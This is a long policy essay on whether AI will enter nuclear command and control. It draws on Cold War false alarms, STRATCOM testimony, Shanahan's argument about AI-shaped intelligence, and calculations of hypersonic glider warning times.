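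The Personnel Reliability Program is only indirect evidence, however, because it certifies people, not software. Safety staff may even want to use AI themselves. Lin suggests using it to sort through information from continuous evaluation and flag cases for human review, or to recognize authorized staff by the way they walk. He also notes that people in nuclear commands almost certainly write papers with software that suggests the next word. Certifiers can inspect a launch console thoroughly and never see the program that helped write a commander's briefing. Modernization might make certification even less of an obstacle to AI, since new equipment needs approval anyway, and adding AI then could be easier than reopening a system that has already passed.

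### Other routes to war

The AI Frontiers author is not optimistic about nuclear war in general. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700, or 16% as many, but the author doubts that leaders would tolerate having only 16% of a rival's AI capability. They also can't count that capability as they count warheads, so they are likely to misjudge it. Faked images have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. And maneuvering hypersonic missiles could, in the author's estimate, cut the decision window from between 15 and 30 minutes to single digits. (Blair's estimate for an ordinary missile attack is already about seven.)

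These dangers somewhat weaken the restraint argument. A leader who fears falling behind and has only minutes to decide is under the pressure that the opposing forecast describes. Such a leader would probably still refuse to give up the decision, as the essay argues, but could easily want more help from machines before making it. The essay gives much less reason why a government would refuse that help.

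### Evidence that would weaken this view

If a state with secure submarines removed a human check from its warning process to save a few minutes, that would count against both the submarine argument and the argument about the consequences of a false launch. China is the strongest case for the claim that autocrats don't give away the power to launch. The claim would fail there if Xi or a successor let regional commanders, or an automatic system, launch after losing contact with Beijing.

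The argument that certification will slow adoption would look weak if reviewers approved a machine-learning program for attack warning as quickly as they approve ordinary office software. The argument that public opinion will restrain governments would be weaker if a democratic government admitted that AI was recommending nuclear options to its leader and voters didn't care. Using AI to schedule repairs would not count against these arguments, because almost nobody on the restraint side objects to it.

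Governments would try to keep most of these changes secret, so the lack of reports is only modest evidence of restraint. Budget requests and testimony to legislatures are more likely than announcements to reveal a change, and outsiders might learn of one only after a false alarm.

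## The view that the launch order stays human while AI supplies what it rests on

The forecast and the argument for restraint could each be right about a different part of NC3. Presidents may well keep the decision to launch while AI supplies more and more of the information they base it on. That would preserve decisional separation but not functional separation.

Shanahan (2025) makes the fullest argument for this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Jack Shanahan is a retired US Air Force general who led Project Maven, a Pentagon program that applies AI to military intelligence. He considers automated launch a grave danger, but one that people understand well and can prohibit fairly easily. He worries more that leaders will place false confidence in a picture of events that AI helped make, perhaps without knowing that it did. This could happen even if no government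 deliberately connects AI to NC3, as long as AI keeps spreading through the offices and sensors around it.

### How false confidence could arise

Shanahan treats a launch decision as the end of a long process that draws on many systems, many of them outside NC3. An error in one model can spread to others that use its output. People under stress are also prone to automation bias, accepting a machine's output when they should trust their own judgment or other evidence. Software for conventional intelligence and surveillance carries the same risks, and nuclear decision-makers may also not know that anyone used it.

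Shanahan thinks language models may be the more immediate risk because they seem so far from nuclear weapons. A staff officer might use one to summarize reports for an unrelated purpose, and a nuclear planner might later rely on the summary without learning where it came from. When he wrote, in September 2025, federal agencies were still piloting these tools. In 2026 the Pentagon's platform for them, GenAI.mil, had nearly 2 million users, according to GovCIO Media.

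Such an error could matter in missile warning, because analysts read the sensor data in light of the international situation. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a certain satellite signal is 1,000 times as likely during a real attack as at any other time. If the analysts had put the chance of an attack that night at one in a million, the signal would raise it to about one in 1,000. If faulty intelligence had already persuaded them that the chance was one in 10,000, the same signal would raise it to about one in 11. Physically separating the intelligence software from the warning computers would not prevent this, because the analysts would still interpret the warning data using what the faulty intelligence had led them to believe.

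Leaders acted on bad intelligence long before AI, and Shanahan concedes that some of these effects may differ little from those of the past. He also gives no case in which AI has misled a nuclear staff. AI could, however, cause more reports to share the same mistake. If five offices use the same model, their reports may agree because of the model rather than the facts, and a commander who treats them as five independent confirmations will be far too confident.

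Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also wants studies of how AI in neighboring systems could influence nuclear decisions, though he admits that no current simulation can capture the whole enterprise in a real crisis.

### What AI does in American NC3

The analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) told War on the Rocks that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though they gave cybersecurity for NC3 as an example of continuing progress. Their judgment supports the argument for restraint within NC3 itself. But Shanahan expects hidden influence on nuclear decisions to begin in planning and intelligence analysis, where the Pentagon is putting its effort.

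Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. That is hard to reconcile with other accounts from the same year, unless "directly" is read very narrowly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes a workshop where 30 specialists and officials broadly agreed that AI was already part of early warning and signal processing. They counted rule-based software as AI, which may explain some of the difference. It doesn't explain why General Anthony Cotton, who commanded STRATCOM before Correll, called for "tailored incorporation" of AI and machine learning into the cyber defenses of NC3 in his March 2025 Senate testimony. Air Force and Space Force officers proposed further uses at a symposium covered in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help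 Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer by Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), covers the earlier automation.

Together these sources give a rough inventory of AI uses. "Planned" means officials have said they are working on a use, and "proposed" means someone has only suggested it.

| Task | Use | Public status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
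| Sensor processing | Rule-based software that combines warning data | Fielded | Federation of American Scientists |
| Sensor processing | Machine learning that tells warheads from decoys | Proposed, perhaps under study | Saltini and colleagues |
| Cyber defense | Tools that detect intrusions into NC3 networks | Tested in a pilot, with AI planned | Cotton |
| Maintenance | Predicting failures and planning upgrades | Proposed for NC3, fielded elsewhere in the Pentagon | TWZ |
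| Conference with the president | More secure and resilient connections | Upgrade planned, no AI role described | Cotton |
| Adaptive planning | Faster preparation of strike options | Planned | TWZ |
| Order transmission | Composing the launch message after a human decision | Fielded, as pre-programmed automation | Saltini and colleagues |
| Order transmission | Choosing the fastest and safest route | Proposed | TWZ |

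None of the fielded uses clearly involves machine learning. Machine learning is used in related systems such as NORAD's Pathfinder and, TWZ reports, in tools that help monitor domestic airspace. Participants in the 2025 workshop thought the United States was probably exploring machine learning for nuclear forces, but couldn't tell whether it was considering generative AI.

Cyber defense has gone furthest. Congress ordered a Cyber Instrumentation Pilot, led by STRATCOM, that is supposed to give NC3 a common way to detect intrusions on any hardware. Cotton says the planned conference system will also be "cyber-instrumented", so AI may enter the president's conference through its security software before anyone uses it to help the people talking. Software that watches for intruders can create risks even though it doesn't touch the content of a warning or an order. A program that watches many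 networks needs some connection to all of them, and if it can cut off a suspicious link, a false alarm could block a real message.

The workshop participants agreed that using AI for maintenance carried little risk. They put planning, targeting and decision support in the higher-risk group, because people have less reliable data to check the results against and less time to check them. Cotton was still keen on AI for planning. In November 2024, TWZ quoted him imagining a president who asks how to carry out some objective. Cotton said he might currently have to ask for a couple of hours, and he wanted to be able to answer in a couple of minutes.

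The proposal for transmitting orders came from Major General Ty Neuman, a planner at the Air Force command that runs bombers and ICBMs. He expects future messages to have a hundred possible paths from the president to the forces, some of them compromised. He thinks a human operator could not tell which path was safe, so AI would choose one. He also insists on keeping a human in the loop because the AI's data might be corrupt, but an operator who can't judge the paths can't really check the AI's choice. The president would still give the order, but its delivery would depend partly on the software.

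### Strategic Command's changing words

STRATCOM's public language has become more confident in two years. In October 2024, Cotton told an intelligence conference that AI "will enhance" decision-making but must never make the decisions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024). He asked for research on cascading effects, unexpected behavior and the indirect use of AI in nuclear decisions. Shanahan published nearly the same list of worries 11 months later, so the command must already have known about them.

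In March 2025, Cotton told senators that STRATCOM "will use" AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Saltini and colleagues point out that this was the command's first annual statement to Congress with a section on AI in NC3. They also report that Cotton called AI "central" to modernizing NC3, but the section itself is more modest. It describes opportunities to "bridge the gap" toward adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture and the command's need for data scientists. By Cotton's own account, then, AI was not yet a normal part of that architecture.

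A year later, Correll said in testimony quoted by Kimball that AI and machine learning were now integral to the command's mission. Either the gap closed very quickly or "the mission" covers much more than NC3.

The second explanation fits better. STRATCOM's six assigned responsibilities are strategic deterrence, nuclear operations, NC3, global strike, operations in the electromagnetic spectrum, and missile threat assessment, according to the answers Correll gave senators before his confirmation in *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. Several produce enormous amounts of data that staff could sort with AI without connecting it to a warning or launch system. When Correll described the Pentagon's current work at a 2026 symposium, he mentioned modernizing NC3 and integrating AI as separate items, Salem reports in *STRATCOM*. In August 2026, he said the United States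 was "not where we need to be yet" in deploying new technologies, partly because intelligence data remained confined to individual agencies and commands, according to GovCIO Media.

There is some evidence on the other side, since missile threat assessment is close to warning, and by 2026 Scharre and Depp described AI in NC3 cybersecurity as already in progress. "Integral" therefore probably means mostly staff work, plus some cyber defense inside NC3. The difference isn't very important for Shanahan's argument, because the same staff helps form the view that the STRATCOM commander gives the president in a missile attack.

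### Whether AI would give a president more time

Supporters expect AI to reduce false alarms and leave more time to think, a gain Cotton described as more "decision space". Saltini and colleagues assume that software combining data from several kinds of sensor will filter out mistaken detections and confirm real threats sooner. Shanahan also says better warning from AI could be stabilizing, but he thinks the risks of much faster decisions would outweigh such benefits.

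In Blair's timeline, roughly ten minutes pass before the president starts to deliberate. If software saved four of them, the president would have 11 minutes to deliberate instead of seven. But ground radars would confirm the attack no sooner, so during the four extra minutes the warning would come from satellites alone. A president could use that time to find advisers and ask what else might explain the signal, or could order a launch sooner on weaker evidence.

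Critics fear that AI is more likely than supporters admit to shorten the time leaders have to decide. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop warned that this could happen because quick analysis encourages quick decisions and speeds up the whole conflict. Cotton promised both more space for decisions and faster ones, so his statements are consistent with either result. An adversary could also cancel out any time saved. Correll warned in August 2026 that potential adversaries could use the most advanced AI to support targeting in ways that "compress decision timelines", according to Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026).

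The workshop participants also pointed out that governments can create decision time in other ways, such as changing doctrine, and no one there knew of an agreed method for comparing those ways with AI. If the United States stopped planning to launch its ICBMs on warning, it would gain hours rather than minutes, though it would risk losing the missiles in their silos. Anyone who justifies AI by the time it saves should have to show that AI is better than that alternative or explain why the alternative is unacceptable.

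Whether AI would reduce false alarms depends on what causes them. It could plausibly get better than present software at recognizing a decoy or a faulty sensor. It would do much less against convincing false data, such as an enemy's forgery or the training tape that triggered a false alarm in the American warning system in 1979. It would also need usable data, and Cotton said during his command that STRATCOM still had "a long way to go" in centralizing its own, Breaking Defense reported. The case for better filtering is reasonable but unproven without published error rates for such a system.

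### What secrecy hides

Public sources don't show which NC3 systems contain machine learning or how often it makes mistakes. Saltini and colleagues list decision-assistance software that presents options to leaders at STRATCOM and NORAD. Outsiders don't know whether it ranks those options or only displays them, which matters a great deal when a president has seven minutes to decide.

Saltini and her coauthors acknowledge that they inferred parts of their account because so much of NC3 is classified. They call it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI is already underway, and much of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic work with the US nuclear laboratories. This is weak evidence because the laboratories design weapons and do research but don't run the warning and launch networks, so a model that helps a physicist at Los Alamos may never inform a launch order.

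Outsiders know little more about the rules for AI in NC3 than about the equipment. The Federation of American Scientists states that no government guidance exists to manage this use of AI, but elsewhere in the same account it reports only that participants at an unclassified meeting knew of none. A secret review process could exist, though it would do little to reassure outsiders.

Official statements can't fill the gap, because commanders have reasons both to exaggerate AI's role and to play it down. They want Congress to pay for new technology, and Cotton said adversaries "must know" that American nuclear command was ready at all times, so he had a motive to make it sound advanced. He also had a motive to calm the public, and TWZ reports that in November 2024 he promised STRATCOM would never have a machine like the one that controls the missiles in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

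Security clearances would solve only part of the problem. If Shanahan is right about unlabeled summaries and assessments, even an official with access to everything might be unable to tell how much of a briefing came from a model. Foreign governments know even less. Workshop participants feared that these governments would assume the worst, perhaps even that a rival had connected its warning sensors to an automatic launch system. Shanahan thinks such a belief could be destabilizing even if it were false.

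## What nuclear states did under time pressure in the Cold War

A Soviet bomber needed hours to reach North America, but an ICBM needed only about 30 minutes, so from the late 1950s both superpowers had to rebuild their command systems to work within that time. This is the closest historical test of the two forecasts because it combined rivalry, short warning and new computers. If the erosion forecast is right, each side should have handed more and more of the process to machines and taken little back, whereas if the restraint argument is right, both should have kept the decision with humans and coped with the time pressure in other ways.

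### What speed produced

The United States computerized warning first. In the 1950s, it and Canada built a network of more than 400 radar stations to watch for bombers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, and the SAGE system brought computers into that work. The United States also built the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), which used huge radars in Greenland, Alaska and England to detect missiles. These radars gave about 15 minutes of warning, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Infrared satellites, which followed around 1970, raised this to between 25 and 30 minutes without removing anyone from the process. By 1981, NORAD's system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, according to GAO's audit *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

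The forces also became faster. By the late 1950s, Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and later the ICBMs, kept many bombers on alert. According to the National Security Archive, the scientist Jerome Wiesner pointed out in 1959 that early detection could make launch on warning possible, and BMEWS provided a rudimentary version of it.

By 1979 the American war plan included an option to launch under attack. William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, objected that warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that ICBMs were under attack, and that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos, according to the National Security Archive (2019). In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described a conference call at four that morning about a radar that had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile heading for the sea off Oregon.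 The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

Presidents also delegated some authority in advance. In the late 1950s, Eisenhower approved instructions that let certain senior commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack cut off the president or left no time to reach him. His successors kept versions of these instructions in force, and the records became public only decades later. Fear of a surprise strike had moved some authority from the president to commanders, though not to machines. Eisenhower's deliberate delegation weakens the claim that leaders never share their most important power.

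### What slowed the process down

Many of the safeguards followed a scare. Hays writes that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy's advisers at times felt they were losing control of the nuclear forces, and that Air Force leaders had authorized aggressive flights by armed bombers without the president's explicit approval. The crisis led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow and sped up the introduction of electronic locks on weapons. Work on the locks had already begun, since a presidential memorandum on locks for weapons in NATO dates from four months before the crisis. The hotline was direct but not especially fast, and slowness may even have helped. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) summarizes a roundtable at which a panelist argued that human diplomatic channels let governments move with more restraint.

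The US Air Force stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on routine airborne alert in 1968, after crashes in Spain and Greenland had scattered radioactive material. Airborne alert protected bombers from a surprise attack, so ending it traded some readiness for safety. By then the United States had an alternative in missile submarines, which had been on patrol since 1960. It had responded to having less time to decide partly by building forces that did not need to fire immediately.

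The United States also separated the people who judged whether an attack was under way from the people who would respond to it. NORAD assessed the warning, and SAC carried out orders. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators, found that this separation had weakened slightly. SAC had taken over managing and maintaining the warning sensors, partly because Congress had pressed the Air Force to shrink a headquarters, but NORAD's commander still decided what the data meant. This was a small case of the erosion that the forecast describes, though the motive was to save money rather than time. The senators met nobody who wanted to merge NORAD's judgment with the response, although there had been little formal study of the question, and they recommended keeping the two apart.

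Hart and Goldwater also said that dual phenomenology had been a basic feature of the warning system for many years. It therefore predates the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 and helped end both.

### Four false alarms

On October 5, 1960, soon after the BMEWS radar in Greenland began operating, it picked up echoes from the rising moon, and its computers reported a missile attack. In the usual account, NORAD's deputy commander, Roy Slemon, asked where Khrushchev was. The Soviet leader was at the United Nations in New York, which made an attack very unlikely. Officers soon recognized the alarm as false, and engineers changed the system to reject echoes from the moon.

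By the late 1970s, doubtful warnings were routine. Hart and Goldwater report that in the 18 months to June 1980, duty officers at the main command posts held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America, or nearly two a week. Four led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in people as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. None led to a missile attack conference, which includes the president.

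The worst of the four began on November 9, 1979, when NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The system automatically sent the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident in a memorandum to President Carter, which Odom (1979) passed on in *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false. But SAC and the Pentagon also received data directly from the sensors, and within a minute officers there saw that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. They judged the attack false in under six minutes. By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post, without the president, had taken off or were about to.

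Software for testing the computers had somehow moved into the live display, so the National Security Archive calls the usual account, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. The false data entered NORAD's computer after the sensors, and the people who doubted the warning did so by checking the sensors. This weakens Lin's argument that an AI would have taken the tape for a real attack. Software with the same direct feeds might have detected the contradiction, but software that relied on NORAD's computer would have treated the false data as real.

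Accounts differ on how far the forces reacted. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown wrote his account within two weeks of the event, though he also wanted to reassure the president. Carter wrote on the account that he should have heard immediately, and his deputy national security adviser complained that nobody could work out from it what had happened. Both comments appear in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, a collection of official records.

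Afterwards, NORAD banned staff from connecting the test computer to the main system without first warning everyone concerned. It then built a separate test center for $16 million.

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check its lines. They had the same format as a real attack report, but with zeros for the number of missiles. Seven months later, a cheap chip failed and replaced some of the zeros with 2s. At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had detected nothing, but SAC still sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Within minutes, officers at every command post had concluded that the data were false, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different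 attacks.

The incident lasted about 30 minutes, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Programmers then installed software to recognize the error if it recurred. It recurred three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. The new software failed to identify it immediately, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

At least one senior official may have believed one of these alarms. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, who served on the White House staff and later ran the CIA, Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, with a call at three in the morning and told him in a second call that 2,200 missiles were coming. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute from phoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security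 Archive dated this to November 1979, and Kimball dates it to June 1980. June fits better, since that alarm began in the middle of the night and lasted long enough for three calls. If the June date is right, Brzezinski was preparing for war at about the time the officers closest to the sensors were concluding that there was no attack.

The 1980 failures led to more changes than the 1979 tape had. NORAD gave its staff a display of what the computers were sending to other command posts, which they could not see before, and stopped using blank attack reports to test its lines. In *Missile Warning Incident*, Brzezinski said that a permanent secure telephone link let people override a false computer warning sooner. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers at any indication of attack, but under most conditions he now had to compare NORAD's report with sensor data first. In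 1979, the computers had automatically sent the false attack to three countries. GAO found that NORAD's commander now released all outgoing warnings, so the Air Force had put a person back into a step it had once automated.

Official judgments of the danger vary. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war. GAO said in 1985 testimony that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be true, because sending bombers into the air would be a premature reaction but would still leave many steps before war. The senators worried instead about the "always" half of the requirement. They saw confusion after officers had identified the data as false, and wondered whether those officers could have handled a real attack that began with a few stray errors.

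The fourth false alarm came on September 26, 1983, when a new Soviet satellite warning system reported the launch of one American ICBM, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors within minutes that the alarm was false. He later said he thought the United States would not start a war with five missiles, and that he didn't trust a system that had been rushed into service. Ground radars later confirmed that no missiles were coming. Investigators blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds, engineers revised the software, and Petrov was reprimanded for failing to keep his log.

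Petrov had to judge whether the alarm was real before a second kind of sensor could check it. In the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers mainly had to compare two sources of data, which software can do if it doesn't share the fault that caused the alarm. Petrov's reasoning about what an American president would do is much harder to automate. His distrust of a new warning system also helped him, and an officer whose system had been right for years might have been more prone to automation bias.

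### Why people stayed in Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closest to automating launch. It developed Perimeter because it feared an American strike that would kill its leaders and cut their communications. According to the National Security Archive, if leaders were out of contact and nuclear weapons had exploded, a few officers in a deep bunker could fire rockets that would transmit launch orders to the ICBMs. David Hoffman reports in his book *The Dead Hand* that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it because they did not want to leave the final decision to a computer. With a fully automatic system, a false alarm like the American ones could have started a war with nobody in a position to stop it. Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on Soviet nuclear command, said Perimeter was also designed so that leaders could wait out an ambiguous warning, knowing that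 retaliation was certain. Most of this evidence comes from recollections, not planning documents, and it doesn't show how freely the bunker crew could have refused to launch. Bruce Blair was uneasy that Perimeter entrusted launch orders to so few people, with so much automation around them. By these accounts, though, the Soviet government kept the last human step despite a strong motive to remove it.

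### What the record supports

Both superpowers automated much of their warning, but neither is known to have automated the decision to launch. They could have built a dead hand, a system that retaliates automatically, without machine learning, so a lack of technology doesn't explain the difference. It may explain why computers didn't help advise leaders, though. No program of that period could draft a strike option or summarize a rival's intentions, so governments never had to refuse such a program. The Cold War is therefore good evidence about decisional separation but weak evidence about functional separation.

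The United States also reversed some steps after its forces had come to depend on them, contrary to the premise that nobody does. It ended airborne alert and put a person in charge of outgoing warnings, but it did so after something had visibly gone wrong. The option to launch under attack never failed publicly, and the United States kept it despite Odom's objections and after the Cold War ended. When a practice is dangerous only in a rare situation, people may see no reason to stop it until that situation arises.

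Four alarms are also too few to show that human judgment is reliable. If each had carried a 20% chance of ending in nuclear war, there would still have been a 41% chance that all four ended safely. The sample is also biased, because an alarm that ended in nuclear war might have left nobody to study it, so historians would find a record of sound judgment even if the officers had only been lucky. American failures are better documented than Soviet ones, since American files from 1979 and 1980 are open and most Soviet files are not.

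The timing of the alarms was also fortunate. None came while the two countries were fighting or close to it, although relations in 1983 were very bad. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues, in criticism summarized by the National Security Archive, that officers might have reacted more strongly if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test. That nearly happened in 1980. On March 15, Soviet submarines fired four missiles in an exercise near the Kuril Islands. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the possible impact points for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The chip failed 80 days later. If it had failed on the night of the exercise, SAC's officers would have checked the sensors, as they did in June, and found real missiles in the air.

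## Whether hypersonic missiles shorten warning enough to require AI

Cold War leaders had half an hour or less to make a launch decision, and they kept a person in it. Hypersonic missiles are the usual reason for expecting their successors to have much less time. A hypersonic glide vehicle rides a large rocket to the edge of space, separates from it, and steers as it glides through the upper atmosphere. The AI Frontiers author names Russia's Avangard, China's DF-27 and the American Dark Eagle as the main examples. Glide vehicles can steer around sensors, so a defender detects them late, and the author therefore expects the decision window to shrink to less than ten minutes. Orlando puts it at three minutes, according to RTVI, and says this pressure has led some experts to call for an AI dead hand.

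The argument is therefore that late detection leaves less time to respond, so machines are needed to assess an attack faster than people can. Physics supports the claim about late detection much better than the claim that machines are needed.

### Flight times

Gliders are not much faster than ICBMs, as the AI Frontiers author acknowledges. Tracy and Wright published the most detailed public calculation in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (2021). They modeled a one-ton glider resembling the HTV-2, an American experimental vehicle, and compared it with a ballistic warhead of the same weight on the same rocket. They used a lift-to-drag ratio of 2.6 for the glider, which Acton had derived in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons* (2015) from the HTV-2's test flights.

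In their model, the glide begins about ten minutes after launch, 3,100 km from the launch site, at an altitude of 49 km and a speed of 6.1 km per second. Drag then slows the vehicle, and a glider that starts at 6 km per second loses half its speed over 6,000 km. A ballistic warhead keeps its speed because it spends most of its flight above the atmosphere, but its normal path climbs more than 1,000 km, which lengthens the trip. A ballistic missile can also turn toward the horizon soon after launch and fly a flatter path, which avoids most of the climb and drag, so it arrives before the glider.

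| Weapon and path | Distance | Flight time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM, normal path | 8,500 km | About 30 minutes | Standard ballistic equations |
| Glide vehicle | 8,500 km | About 28 minutes | Calculated from Tracy and Wright's values |
| ICBM, flattened path, half-ton warhead | 8,500 km | About 21 minutes | Tracy and Wright |
| Submarine missile, normal path | 2,000 km | About 13 minutes | Standard ballistic equations |
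| Submarine missile, flattened path | 2,000 km | About 7 minutes | Assumes an average of 5 km per second |

(The two normal paths are the most fuel-efficient ones, with a minute or so added for the engine burn.)

Over 8,500 km, the glider arrives about two minutes sooner than an ordinary ICBM but about seven minutes later than a warhead launched by the same rocket on a flattened trajectory. The comparison slightly favors the flattened trajectory because it assumes a half-ton warhead, but Tracy and Wright found that trajectory faster at equal weight too. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast leaves far less warning time than any of these intercontinental weapons. That problem is also old, and Wright and the physicist Lisbeth Gronlund published a technical study of submarine-launched missiles on flattened trajectories in 1992.

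### What satellites can see

A long-range glider needs the same kind of rocket as an ICBM, so satellites should detect its launch just as early. After that, the glider may be easier for satellites to follow than a ballistic warhead. The air heats the glider's surface to well over 1,000°C for much of the flight, while a warhead coasting through space is usually no warmer than a summer day.

Tracy and Wright compared the glider's infrared glow with what American satellites can detect. The older Defense Support Program satellites, which date from the 1970s, could detect a glider that started at 6 km per second for the first 19 minutes of its glide, by which time it would have covered about three quarters of its maximum range. The newer Space-Based Infrared System could detect it for almost the whole glide.

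Congress's auditors are more pessimistic. In *Missile Warning Satellites*, GAO (2026) writes that rivals are designing hypersonic weapons that current satellites cannot easily detect, identify or track. GAO gives this as part of the Pentagon's reason for building new satellites, and Tracy and Wright think military organizations have exaggerated what hypersonic weapons can do in order to win support for their programs. But their own calculation is uncertain. It assumes that the satellite looks straight down, while the older satellites orbit above the equator and might receive only half as much signal from a glider near the poles, where the routes between Russia and the United States run. The newer system's real sensitivity is secret, so Tracy and Wright used a 2004 estimate for a similar, hypothetical system.

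The two accounts also differ partly in what they cover. GAO includes shorter-range "tactical" weapons, which Tracy and Wright did not model and which would probably be slower and cooler. A satellite can also detect a launch without being able to follow the vehicle afterwards. General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, described roughly that situation to the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2026. He said that the United States already detects long-range launches very well, and that new satellites would let it follow missiles all the way to impact (*To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Space Command*, 2026). The dispute is therefore mainly about the middle and end of the flight. Neither account gives much reason to think that an intercontinental glider could be launched unnoticed.

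### What ground radar loses

A ground radar can't see below its horizon. On a smooth Earth, an object at height *h* comes into view at a distance along the ground of

*d* = *R* × arccos(*R* / (*R* + *h*)),

where *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. For a glider at 40 km, this gives about 710 km. The lower atmosphere bends radar waves slightly around the curve of the Earth, and engineers usually allow for that by pretending the Earth is a third larger, which raises the distance to about 820 km.

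In Tracy and Wright's model, a glider at 40 km is flying at about 4 km per second and still slowing, so it would take about three and a half minutes to cover those 820 km. At 5 km per second it would take under three minutes, but that speed is a little too high for the altitude, because a glider has to descend as it slows. A glider still flying at 6 km per second would be at about 50 km, come into view some 920 km away and arrive in a little over two and a half minutes. Radar gives roughly three minutes of warning in both the 4 and 6 km per second cases.

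A ballistic warhead on a 10,000 km flight rises over the radar's horizon when it is about 1,200 km up and 3,600 km away, and it lands about 11 minutes later. This calculation treats the radar beam as straight, because its bending matters much less for an object so far above the atmosphere. On an 8,500 km flight, the radar would give about a minute more warning.

All these figures assume that the radar is beside the target. The United States has radars much farther forward, in places such as Greenland and Alaska, which is why radar confirms an ICBM attack between minutes 10 and 15 in Blair's account. One of those radars would also detect a glider that flew over it. But a glider can turn, and a detour of about 900 km would keep it out of that radar's view, though this would somewhat reduce its range.

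In the worst case, then, radar would confirm a 28-minute glider attack at about minute 25, but on Blair's schedule the president has to decide by minute 17. The satellite warning would arrive as early as before, so the president would still have Blair's seven minutes, but not the second kind of sensor that dual phenomenology requires. A president who wanted to launch before impact would have to rely on infrared data alone.

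Orlando's three minutes is close to the radar figure, so it would fit a country without satellites to detect launches. The United States and Russia have such satellites, and Tracy and Wright wrote that China was reportedly building its own with Russian help. The argument for AI is much stronger for a state with only ground radar, which would lose most of its warning.

Defenders also lose knowledge of the target. Once a ballistic missile's engines stop, its path shows roughly where the warhead will land. A glider at the start of its glide could still reach targets spread over thousands of kilometers. The uncertainty shrinks as the glider slows. By the time it is too cool for the newer satellites to see, it could fly only another 400 km forward or 200 km to the side, which leaves an area about the size of Pennsylvania. In their 2023 follow-up, *Hypersonic Weapons*, Wright and Tracy found that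 a glider apparently must stay fast throughout its glide to evade missile defenses. That speed keeps it hot, so one weapon would have difficulty evading both interceptors and satellites.

For several minutes, though, the STRATCOM commander might be unable to tell the president whether the weapon was heading for missile silos or for Washington. Neither infrared sensors nor radar would show whether it carried a nuclear warhead, and some hypersonic weapons, such as Dark Eagle, are conventional.

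How much the lost warning time matters depends on the size of the attack. A strike meant to destroy all the American ICBMs would need hundreds of warheads, and unless Russia had hundreds of gliders, most would be ballistic and forward radars would detect them. Gliders are better suited to a small attack on command centers or on the radars themselves. Most of the silos would survive such an attack, so the president would lose few missiles by waiting, but the attack could kill the president and the other people who can give orders.

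### What software could do about it

Following a glider is a hard computing problem. Software has to connect a moving hot spot from one satellite's view to the next, filter out reflections and fires, and keep updating the area that the vehicle can still reach. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing a machine-learning program to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. The program uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Agahi also suggests using AI to compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier launches, and to detect when a sensor is failing. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and look for connections that analysts miss.

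These tools could be very useful, but missiles can be tracked without machine learning. Tracy and Wright quote a 1976 description of how the Defense Support Program followed ballistic missiles. The system separated real signals from noise, looked for more signals nearby, assembled them into tentative tracks and tested each track against set criteria. Faster computers running better versions of such rules might be enough to track gliders, and reviewers could read the rules. Machine learning might do better against cluttered backgrounds, although it would have few flights of foreign gliders to learn from.

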